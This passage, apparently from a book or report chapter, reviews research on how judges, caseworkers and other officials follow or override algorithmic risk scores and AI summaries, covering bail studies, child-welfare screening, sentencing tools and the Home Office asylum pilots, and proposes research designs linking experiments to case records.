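The Allegheny call workers were right to discount scores that a system fault had inflated, but most overrides concern scores that the software calculated correctly. An official who overrides a correctly calculated score may have useful private information, or may be replacing a reasonable prediction with a worse one. The override rate can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened if officials had followed the recommendations. In bail cases, that includes estimating how people whom judges never released would have behaved if released.

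### A simulation with New York bail records

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), an influential early study, compared judges' release decisions with a model's, using the fact that some New York City judges release more people than others. The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since the records show how they behaved. A machine-learning model was then used to select more of them for detention, until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. In the simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

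In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues used a second model to predict the judges' own decisions. The results suggested that a key problem was judges treating "noise" as useful information.

The simulation replaces the judge with software, so it cannot show what a judge adds by departing from advice. To study this, later researchers adapted both of the simulation's ideas, comparing judges at equal release rates and modelling their decisions.

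### Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail hearings before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The release rate still fell by 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, which shows that judges paid attention to the tool.

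A judge who overrides the tool may accept its predictions and disagree only with its threshold for release. To separate this preference from skill, the study holds the release rate fixed:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people a judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share.

Misconduct means a missed hearing or a new arrest before the case ended. A positive result means that the judge chose worse than the tool would have. The judge's half of the formula is in the records. Estimating the tool's half takes several steps:

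1. The court ran day and night with judges on a rota. Among defendants who arrived at similar times, chance largely determined who got which judge, so the judges had comparable caseloads.
2. The researchers take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. For each judge, they work out what share of this group the judge released and how many of those released went on to misbehave.
3. They fit a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates the misconduct rate if the whole group had gone free.
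4. They repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the tool's misconduct rate at release rates from about 70% to 100%.
5. They compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. If the tool had to release 80% of defendants, it would release the 80% with the lowest scores. Three judges dealt with similar samples of these low-scoring people:

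| Judge | Share of the low-scoring group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 12.5% |
| B | 90% | 13.0% |
| C | 95% | 13.5% |
| Line extended to full release | 100% | 14.0% |

A fourth judge also releases 80% of defendants, but releases some with high scores and detains some with low scores. If 16% of the people this judge releases misbehave, the judge has done 2 percentage points worse than the tool. If 13% do, the judge has done 1 percentage point better.

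The method depends heavily on the near-random assignment. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumptions made about the people they detained. The method also assumes a straight line, but this matters little for the lower cut-offs, because at least one judge usually released everybody in the group.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

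On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. The 2.4-point and 69% figures come from the working paper. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% estimates and again describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

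The average effect is well established, with a standard error of only 0.5 points, but it is less certain that some judges beat the tool. In the raw figures 24% did, but a judge with few cases can do so by luck, and adjusting for luck lowers the share to 10%. That estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about a fifth. Differences between judges appear to last. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, a judge who did one point worse relative to the tool in the first half of their cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

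The comparison with a lottery is much more fragile than the comparison with the tool:

| Version of the analysis | Judges who did worse than the tool | Judges who did worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curve in place of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for time and shift | 97% | 41% |
| Missed hearings only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
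| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |
| Other cases only | 81% | 80% |

Releasing defendants by lottery would produce the average misconduct rate for all defendants, which is 14.7% by the study's estimate. Among the people judges actually released, the rate was 15.9%. Both figures can be right only if about 9% of the defendants who stayed in jail, 17% of the total, would have misbehaved. That is surprisingly low, since over 40% of them had the highest risk score, and 29% of the people released with that score misbehaved. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, which becomes almost six points when applied to the small detained group, so the 9% could plausibly be as high as 20%. If it were about 16%, the average judge would match the lottery. The claim that most judges did worse than the tool is therefore safer than the claim that they did worse than a lottery.

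Angelova and colleagues also calculate that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate. The total number of missed hearings and new arrests would still rise, because some of the people now in jail would miss hearings or be arrested again.

Research with a different method also suggests that many harsh overrides do little to reduce reoffending. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, compared judges who often followed recommendations to release with judges who seldom did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, but reoffending did not differ between the people assigned to the two groups. Judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Such tools typically use both already, so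 these judges were reweighting known information more than adding their own.

### Similar override rates, different results

To study how judges differed, Angelova and colleagues separated the 43 judges who very probably did worse than the tool from the other 19. They call the 19 "high-skill", but this group is about three times as large as the 10% of judges who beat the tool, so it probably includes some who did slightly worse than the tool.

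The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so a supervisor could not have told them apart by override rates alone. Of the judges' personal characteristics, only a background in law enforcement significantly predicted which group they were in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

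In theory, too, override rates reveal little about the value of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from the standard rule only a limited number of times, for example because transitional housing is scarce. With one override left and two decisions to go, the caseworker should use it on the first only if the gain exceeds the expected gain from saving it for the second. If every possible gain doubled, this threshold would double too, so the caseworker would override as often as before. The researchers also reconstructed a rule from past decisions in the records of homelessness services in St. Louis. Departures from that rule became more common when places opened up, and peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. These patterns in timing do not measure whether the departures helped the households.

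To find out where the bail judges' results came from, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs. They then estimated how defendants would have behaved if the judges had followed their own predictable habits:

| Misconduct compared with the tool, in percentage points | 19 stronger judges | 43 weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | −1.5 | +3.5 |
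| Part due to predictable use of the tool's inputs | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Remainder | −1.7 | +2.8 |

The researchers sorted the judges into two groups by these same outcomes, so part of the overall gap between the groups results from the sorting. Both groups used the tool's inputs in much the same way, and nearly all of the difference came from something else. That could be private information, used well or badly, or mere inconsistency.

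### Addresses, telephones and an unrelated crime

The judges received a written report on each defendant that contained facts the tool did not use. Angelova and colleagues coded these facts and estimated how each one changed the chance of release for defendants with the same score and record:

| Fact in the report | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
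| No telephone number | −6.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Violent charge against an adult | −4.4 points | −2.0 points |
| Aggravating factor noted by court staff | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |

The weaker judges counted an out-of-state address and a missing telephone number heavily against defendants, though neither was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They gave too little weight to the other two facts, which did predict misconduct. The difference for telephone numbers falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

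These habits explain only a small part of the gap. Adding the coded facts to the model raised the predictable part of the weaker judges' 3.5-point shortfall from 0.7 to 1.0 points, and left the stronger judges' advantage almost entirely unexplained. This is puzzling because the judges had few other sources of private information. They generally decided from the report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

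The stronger judges may have noticed details in the report that the researchers had not coded, or they may have been better at managing the people they released. For defendants with the same score, they were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, 13 points more likely to require supervision, and 10 points less likely to set money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, these judges could have had better results without predicting misconduct better than their colleagues. An agency would then learn more from the conditions they set than from their decisions about whom to release.

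The study also includes a natural experiment on distraction. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge had usually not released that person, and the case gave the judge almost no information about the next defendants, but release rates for other defendants still fell by 5.4 points on average over the judge's next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. Misconduct among those released did not detectably change.

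The reaction mainly affected people whom the tool recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by 0.7 points for white defendants. They fell by 5.6 points among weaker judges and hardly changed among stronger ones, although this difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.064). There are two possible explanations for the extra overrides, neither of which involves the defendant's file. Angelova and colleagues think that the vivid case made a rare event seem more likely. Judges may also have been reminded of the blame they could face for a similar release.

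### Asking the same judges

Angelova and colleagues then surveyed judges whose court records they had already analysed. Between May 2021 and January 2022, 28 of the 62 judges rated how important 19 factors were in their decisions about whether to set money bail. This let the researchers compare each group's answers with the outcomes of its decisions.

Both groups reported giving similar weight to the facts the tool uses, which matches their court records. They differed more on other facts. These are approximate numbers of judges who gave a factor more than the median importance:

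| Factor | Stronger judges (of 11) | Weaker judges (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 2 |
| Gender | 1 | 6 |
| Financial resources | 8 | 6 |
| Mental health | 7 | 4 |
| Substance abuse | 10 | 10 |

The working paper's introduction says that weaker judges place "far more importance" on demographic factors such as race. For race, this claim depends on two people's ratings, and most judges rated it 1 or 2 out of 5. The result for financial resources is more persuasive because it fits the court records, where weaker judges relied more on money bail and had especially poor results when they used it. A judge who sets bail without considering what a defendant can pay will detain some harmless people because they are poor.

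The survey took place more than a year after the last hearings in the data, and judges may not know or admit what influences them. Angelova and colleagues also suggest that teaching weaker judges to consider money and mental health might improve their decisions. The survey cannot show that it would, but a trial of such training could.

### Judges facing an election

If careless overrides are the problem, closer public scrutiny might make judges more careful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using competitive partisan elections for bail judges. Their data covered 38,953 hearings before 55 judges. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare the 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with the other 38.

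Shortly before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that electoral scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

The timing supports Albright's theory that blame affects how judges respond to advice, since the tool's accuracy doesn't change around an election. But a judge who became harsher to please voters would also agree more often with recommendations to detain, even without looking at them. The lack of a change in misconduct is weaker evidence. Suppose the release rate fell by 10 percentage points among the 20% of defendants with a recommendation to detain, and 30% of the extra people detained would have misbehaved. Misconduct across all defendants would then fall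 by only 0.6 points, which a study of 17 judges could easily miss.

### When judges have other aims

All these comparisons measure the quality of decisions by misconduct alone. A judge who releases a mother so that her children do not go into care may deliberately accept a higher risk of misconduct. This choice would look like a mistake because the comparisons leave out the judge's concern for the children (the omitted-payoff problem).

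Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city gives bail judges only one aim and lets them consider a defendant's circumstances only where these are relevant to the risk of misconduct. A judge who releases the mother out of concern for her children therefore departs from the legal mandate, even if the reason is humane. The researchers concede that in such a case they could say the judge did worse than the tool by the legal standard, but not that the judge misjudged the risk.

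They also tested whether judges' other priorities could explain the results. When they counted only new violent arrests, 94% of judges did worse than the tool, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did. At least 74% did worse within every group they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. Judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so those who predicted worse were not giving up accuracy to reduce these disparities.

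These checks rule out the simplest alternatives, but they would not detect a concern that applies across the groups, such as sympathy for parents. The cost measure also uses the lowest available figure for each type of offence and assigns every offence against a person the cost of an assault, so a judge who is good at foreseeing the rare killing gets no extra credit for it.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) takes a more cautious approach that lets judges weigh errors as they like. It tests for pairs of decisions that no consistent weighting could justify. Suppose 35% of the defendants a judge releases from one age group misbehave. The judge also detains people from another age group on the same charge, and more lenient judges' records show that at most 25% of them would have misbehaved if released. Unless the judge values the liberty of the two age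 groups differently, the judge must have misjudged their risks. Private information cannot explain the pattern, because a judge who used it well would have detained the riskier people.

By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes. This is compatible with the 90% figure because it is a minimum and counts only judges whose errors are evident even under assumptions generous to them, whereas Angelova and colleagues count every judge who did worse than a particular tool on average. Rambachan's test still depends on the researcher choosing a factor that affects risk but not the judge's priorities, and critics can dispute that choice.

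Neither method transfers easily to sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Angelova and colleagues make this point and give university admissions as another example. A comparison based on a single outcome would be equally hard to interpret when a welfare caseworker has several legal duties.

### Why Dane County points the other way

In Dane County, the tool alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge without missing significantly fewer offenders. The two studies seem to disagree about whether to trust judges or software, but they compared different things:

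| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Tool | Built and updated for local defendants | Public Safety Assessment with a local recommendation formula |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Strictness of the tool | Close to the judges' own | Much stricter than the judge |
| Measure | Misconduct among released people, at equal release rates | Needless cash bail and missed offenders, at the tool's own threshold |
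| Main assumption | Near-random assignment and a fitted line | Random display of the advice |

The most important difference between the studies is how they handled the threshold. Angelova and colleagues set the tool's release rate to match each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Dane County researchers evaluated the recommendations as issued, so the tool's poor result may come from the formula's strict threshold and not from its ranking. Researchers could test this explanation by applying the Dane County method to a more lenient version of the formula that recommended cash bail exactly as often as the judge imposed it. If the tool still did worse, its ranking would be at fault too.

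The results also depend on how each study defined the decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, a defendant who paid money bail counted as released. In Dane County, the same defendant would have counted as receiving cash bail, which the study treated as an error if the defendant would have behaved well without it. A strict decision could therefore count as an error even when the defendant did not stay in jail.

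The judges also worked under different conditions. The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard both lawyers before deciding. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided before the hearing, prosecutors almost never attended and public defenders said little. Overrides can improve on a recommendation only if officials have useful information the software lacks, and the city's judges had little chance to obtain any. Their poor results are good evidence about judges who decide from a short report, but weaker evidence about judges who hear the case first.

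## Observing officials at work

The bail study in the mid-Atlantic city showed that some judges chose better than the tool, but it did not show what those judges had noticed. Case records usually contain the decision and little of the thinking behind it. Researchers can fill part of this gap by sitting in on meetings, interviewing officials or checking how often they use a tool, but they can usually do this for only a few people.

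### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

The most direct evidence comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues obtained video recordings of these meetings as part of a randomised trial of a risk score. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports. Research assistants transcribed the discussions and timed each stage. The researchers grouped the caseworkers' remarks into themes they drew from the transcripts. They did this twice, then resolved their disagreements.

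The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Scores below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance. Teams with access to the score were told to discuss the report first and open the score afterwards. The transcripts therefore contain the officials' view before they saw the advice, which case files nearly always lack.

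When the score matched that view, the team noted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. Caseworkers also largely ignored scores in the middle of the range, which did not help them decide whether to investigate or close the report. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen displayed the chance of removal at each score, which a team could have used to set a threshold, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

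Caseworkers paid most attention to scores that contradicted their own judgment, but they usually explained the disagreement away. They argued that the software gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular facts, such as parental drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report that had scored 19 after a caseworker pointed out that the child had food and soap and had made it home from school.

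Some of these explanations were sound, since the software did not use the new allegation, but others were wrong. One caseworker attributed a low score to the family having only one drink-driving charge on record, although the software did not use parents' criminal records.

A high score changed the team's decision in only two cases, with scores of 16 and 20. Both times, the team had planned to close the report but decided that someone should investigate it. This fits the results of the wider trial, in which access to the score slightly increased investigations of high-risk children. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a report's score would lead a supervisor to reverse their decision to close it.

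The transcripts are more useful for explaining this behaviour than for measuring it. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they treat as confirmation that the scores rarely changed minds. But their estimate is imprecise, and a score ten points higher could be associated with odds of investigation anywhere from roughly 60% lower to 80% higher. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and they had had little time to form habits with the new tool.

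### Disagreement and race in Allegheny County

When workers disagree with a score, they can change which families the agency investigates. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied this at the Allegheny County hotline, where a system fault had earlier produced wrong scores. They compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, recalculated the results:

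| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Hypothetical rule | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The county never used the hypothetical rule, and the gap in actual decisions hardly changed when the tool arrived, so it is more accurate to say that workers avoided a disparity than that they reduced one. Under the rule, the county would also have investigated more children overall (about 59% of Black and white children, against 47%), so the comparison is uneven. But even under a much stricter rule, with investigations only for children with a mandatory flag, the gap would have been 11.7 points.

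The correction reversed another result. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now say they cannot tell from the data which was more accurate.

The researchers observed and interviewed 13 workers in July 2021 to find out why they disagreed with the tool. In sessions of about three hours, workers thought aloud as they handled reports. One caseworker wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have served no purpose.

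Nine of the 13 said the tool overrated families with a long record of contact with public services and underrated those without one. Private therapy that a family pays for, for example, does not appear in the county's data. Black families tend to have more contact with public services, so workers who discounted scores for this reason would have narrowed the racial gap even without intending to. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers said they did consider how racial bias might have affected who was reported.

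The workers' theory is plausible but not fully correct. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions they were meant to explain, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The interviewers also showed workers statistics on the racial gap before asking how they kept their decisions fair, which may have encouraged them to invent reasons for a result they had just learned about. The case of the child in custody is better evidence, because the researchers watched the caseworker handle it.

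### Combining, ignoring and deferring

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States about three tools. Snow uses "artificing" to mean combining a tool's output with one's own judgement. Nine practitioners did this, five ignored the tool and one deferred to it (some fitted two categories). The nine used the tool to prioritise cases, start conversations earlier or take a second look at a decision to close a case.

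Five conditions were common among these practitioners and largely absent among those who ignored the tool:

- They understood what data the tool used and how it worked.
- They accepted that human judgement has limits and biases.
- They thought the tool helped them do their job.
- They had a chance to suggest improvements.
- The tool's output usually matched their expectations.

The last condition is a poor reason to rely on a tool, and Snow regards it as a form of confirmation bias. The conditions also may not have caused the behaviour, since somebody who ignores a tool is likely to call it useless. The evidence on suggesting improvements is more persuasive because it includes two practitioners who used the same tool and both complained about out-of-date information. One felt that managers ignored her feedback, and she stopped paying attention to the tool. The other joined a project to improve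 the data and kept using the tool.

Five of the 13 practitioners were not yet using the tool at work, so they could only describe what they expected to do, which can differ from how people respond to a particular case. The practitioner whom Snow classed as deferring first said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described an invented child with five flags, whose previous contact with the practitioner had raised no concerns, the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow notes that this could reflect caution about children's safety instead of automation bias, but under either explanation, the practitioner's general answer did not match her response to the specific case.

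Researchers can use case records to test ideas from interviews. Snow found no link between experience and how practitioners used the tools, but had only 13 participants, too few to rule one out. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than did those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed.

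### Judges who did not know they had a tool

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. The tool calculates a score from 0 to 18, but judges see neither the score nor the risk level. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear in a small box on the sentencing form. This is a recommendation that the judge find out more about the defendant, usually by ordering a background report, which might support an alternative to prison.

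For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people, including 15 judges, about the tool. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report.

From court records alone, an analyst might conclude that the judges distrusted algorithms. Some did have doubts, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most wanted more data when sentencing, and three of the four who strongly supported other risk tools did not regularly consult this one. Pruss found more ordinary explanations:

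- **Poor communication:** Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe that their county had the tool.
- **Settled habits:** Judges already had their own rules for when to order a report, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. Ordering one could also keep a defendant in jail for another 60 days or more.
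- **Changes to the design:** After public criticism, the state's sentencing commission removed the risk scores from the form. The same two words could now mean that a defendant was low-risk or high-risk.

Many of these judges had never noticed the tool's recommendation, so they were not meaningfully overriding it. Training them to trust algorithms would not have solved that problem.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss contacted agreed to an interview, and Pruss openly supports campaigns against such technology. But the main finding doesn't depend on the interviews, because the commission's own analysis found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. The low response rate does make it less certain which explanation matters most. Some judges declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so poor communication may matter even more than the interviews suggest.

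### When officials almost never override

The agencies in these studies chose to let researchers in. Snow found British local authorities reluctant to take part because of press coverage of algorithms in children's services. An agency whose staff routinely accept whatever the software recommends may be especially unwilling to be observed, so these studies could understate how common deference is. Reported rates of agreement with the software are much higher in other live systems.

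Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that partners and former partners killed 1,126 women in Spain between 2003 and 2021. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that helps determine what protection the woman receives. In 2024, Spanish officials told the New York Times that police accepted the software's risk level about 95% of the time. That figure predates the new protocol in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

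Agreement was even higher in Poland. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

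Neither figure measures over-reliance, because nobody knows how often the officials would have reached the same result alone. Near-total agreement could have several causes.

Officials may defer to the software because they assume it is more objective than they are. Panoptykon gave this as one reason why Polish clerks rarely changed a profile.

A clerk with a queue of people waiting may have no time to question the algorithm's result. Panoptykon mentioned both this lack of time and clerks' fear of how their superiors would react.

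An official's decision may match the software's advice because the advice is right, or because it reflects what the official already thought. For example, a Spanish officer who believes a woman is in danger may answer the questionnaire in a way that raises her risk level, so the level partly reflects the officer's own judgement.

Before 2025, the rules allowed Spanish officers to raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought the level was too high had to accept it, and appeared in the records as agreeing with it.

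Officials who must explain every decision to override the software, but not every decision to follow it, have a reason to follow it. Suppose that officials would override the software in 20 cases out of 100 if they could do so with one click. They strongly disagree with it in five and have only mild doubts in the other 15. If each override requires half an hour of writing and a supervisor's signature, they might override it only in the five. Agreement would rise from 80% to 95%, although nobody's opinion of the software had changed.

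The burden depends on what the agency accepts as a reason, which in Kentucky could be a few words. In Allegheny County, supervisors had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory flag, but Cheng and colleagues report that they still overrode it for 21% of flagged children. The true rate may be higher, because the uncorrected data behind that figure probably included families whom workers had to investigate anyway. Snow cites a county evaluation that put the override rate at 39%. Requiring officials to give reasons therefore does not necessarily lead to near-total agreement.

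Requiring officials to explain why they overrode an algorithm's advice can discourage careless overrides and leave a record that researchers can study. To avoid favouring agreement with the algorithm, an agency could require a short reason for every decision, or for a random sample of decisions.

An agency could also investigate why its staff agree with the advice so often. If workload is the cause, agreement should rise on busy days. If the paperwork is the cause, a shorter form should lead to more overrides. If the advice matches what officials already think, their decisions should match it about as often when they cannot see it.

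### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Software that summarises a case makes no recommendation, so researchers cannot measure how often officials agree with it. Britain's Home Office has tested two such tools for staff who decide asylum claims. One uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official information about conditions in the applicant's home country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results of pilots run between May and December 2024.

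| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was a 32% reduction, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Staff recorded their own times. The Home Office does not report assigning staff to the two groups at random, so some of the difference could reflect who was in each group.

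Technical specialists checked every interview summary before decision-makers saw it, and removed from the pilot the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. This protected applicants, but it also removed the cases most likely to reveal over-reliance, so the pilot cannot show how often a decision-maker would notice a missing fact. It would not have been easy for decision-makers to check the summaries, because they did not include references to the relevant parts of the transcript.

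The evaluation measured decisions only roughly. Reviewers checked the quality of a sample from each group and upheld a similar proportion, but the Home Office doesn't report the proportion or the sample size. For the interview summaries, it found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and it acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test other characteristics fully. Even a comparison of all 334 cases with all 95 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if half the claims in each group succeeded, so a summary tool that changed the result for one applicant in twenty could go undetected.

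The Home Office looked for over-reliance on the summaries only by interviewing 11 users. None thought the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so because, they said, the tool did not replace any stage of the process. This is weak evidence, since people are often unaware of such influence, as Anthropic's trial with professional analysts showed.

The department has since expanded its use of the tools. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Norris (2025) stated that all asylum decision-makers had access to the country information tool and that a full rollout of the summary tool would follow in the new year. When an MP asked in April 2026 how the department was monitoring early use, Norris (2026), in an answer also titled *Asylum*, replied in part that staff cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. But a summary can still influence the decision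 by affecting which parts of the transcript the official reads closely. Similarly, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools create new text for the decision-maker to consider instead of just organising the existing material.

Outsiders have little information with which to check the department's assurances. In June 2026, the digital rights group Open Rights Group (2026) called for published findings and independent review. The same month, Britain's information regulator decided that the Home Office could withhold the information a member of the public had requested about the pilot evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

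## Linking an experiment to the same officials' case records

The asylum staff the Home Office interviewed did not think AI summaries had influenced their decisions. To check, researchers could give the same staff a summary with a decisive fact missing, see who notices, and then study how each of them decides real claims. A linked design like this joins officials' behaviour in an experiment to the same officials' administrative records.

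Linking the experiment to case records helps explain patterns in those records. For example, two benefits caseworkers, A and B, might look the same in the records because each agrees with the software in 95% of cases. But when researchers give them test files with eight planted errors, A catches seven and B catches two. A probably agrees at work because the software is usually right, while B may be accepting whatever it recommends.

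Researchers can also use the records to test the experiment. If officials who follow wrong advice about invented claimants are no more likely than their colleagues to follow advice about real ones, the experiment is a poor guide to over-reliance at work. If officials catch planted errors in a quiet room but accept nearly every recommendation at their desks, workload or paperwork is a more likely cause than an inability to spot mistakes.

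If researchers run an experiment on one group of officials and study the case records of another, they can compare only the groups' averages, so they cannot answer these questions.

### Four forms of the design

| Form | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past-file experiment | Turn an agency's closed cases into vignettes and give them to its officials | Officials know it is a test |
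| Matched measure | Give officials a task or survey and match each person's result to that person's records | Shows a correlation, not a cause |
| Hidden test cases | Put cases with a known right answer into ordinary work | Takes time from real cases and can cause harm |
| Randomised advice with a prior task | Measure each official's behaviour in a task, then randomise advice in live cases | Needs many officials and many cases |

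An experiment that uses past case files has the weakest link to officials' own work. Green and Chen, for example, built theirs from real court records, but their participants were lay people who had never decided a bail case. An agency could strengthen the link by giving its caseworkers files that their colleagues had decided before it introduced the software, so that researchers could compare the new decisions with the original ones. The files would still lack anything the original caseworker had learned by telephone and not written down.

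### Nurses, dice and absence

*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014) provides a good example of a matched measure. The researchers asked 165 government nurses in Karnataka, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Higher numbers earned more sweets, which the researchers used because they could not give government workers cash. They could not prove that any particular nurse had lied, but a very high total made it likely.

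The researchers compared these totals with the nurses' attendance, which enumerators had checked in surprise visits between July 2010 and November 2012. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent. Across the full range of totals, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 3-point rise in absence, which is significant only at the 10% level. A nurse's total did not predict whether the doctor at the same clinic turned up, so badly run clinics alone do not explain the result.

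Hanna and Wang also asked the nurses whether they agreed with four statements about bribery, connections and promotion, but the answers did not predict absence. Researchers may likewise learn little by asking officials whether they trust their software, and more by watching what they do when its recommendation is wrong.

The dice task is a noisy measure of honesty. An honest nurse's total would average 147, with a standard deviation of about 11. The median total in the study was 152, so an honest nurse would have scored above it by luck about 31% of the time. Such noise usually makes a link look weaker than it is.

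The surprise visits also gave the researchers a record that the nurses had not written. A study of algorithmic advice needs a similar record, such as a system log of what the official saw and when.

### Test cases in live work

Airports put test cases into screeners' live work every day. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

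In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They linked the results to 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose detection rate for artificial threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of finding the real item. That is the difference between the average covert detection rate of 79% and a rate of roughly 85%. Earlier evidence was mixed, with one study they cite finding a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

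They also calculated how many tests each screener needed. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 artificial threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. As the average detection rate rose, screeners' scores became more alike, and the number needed for the same reliability rose from 93 to 189. Scores based on planted errors in algorithmic advice would also be less reliable if the errors were so obvious that nearly every official caught them.

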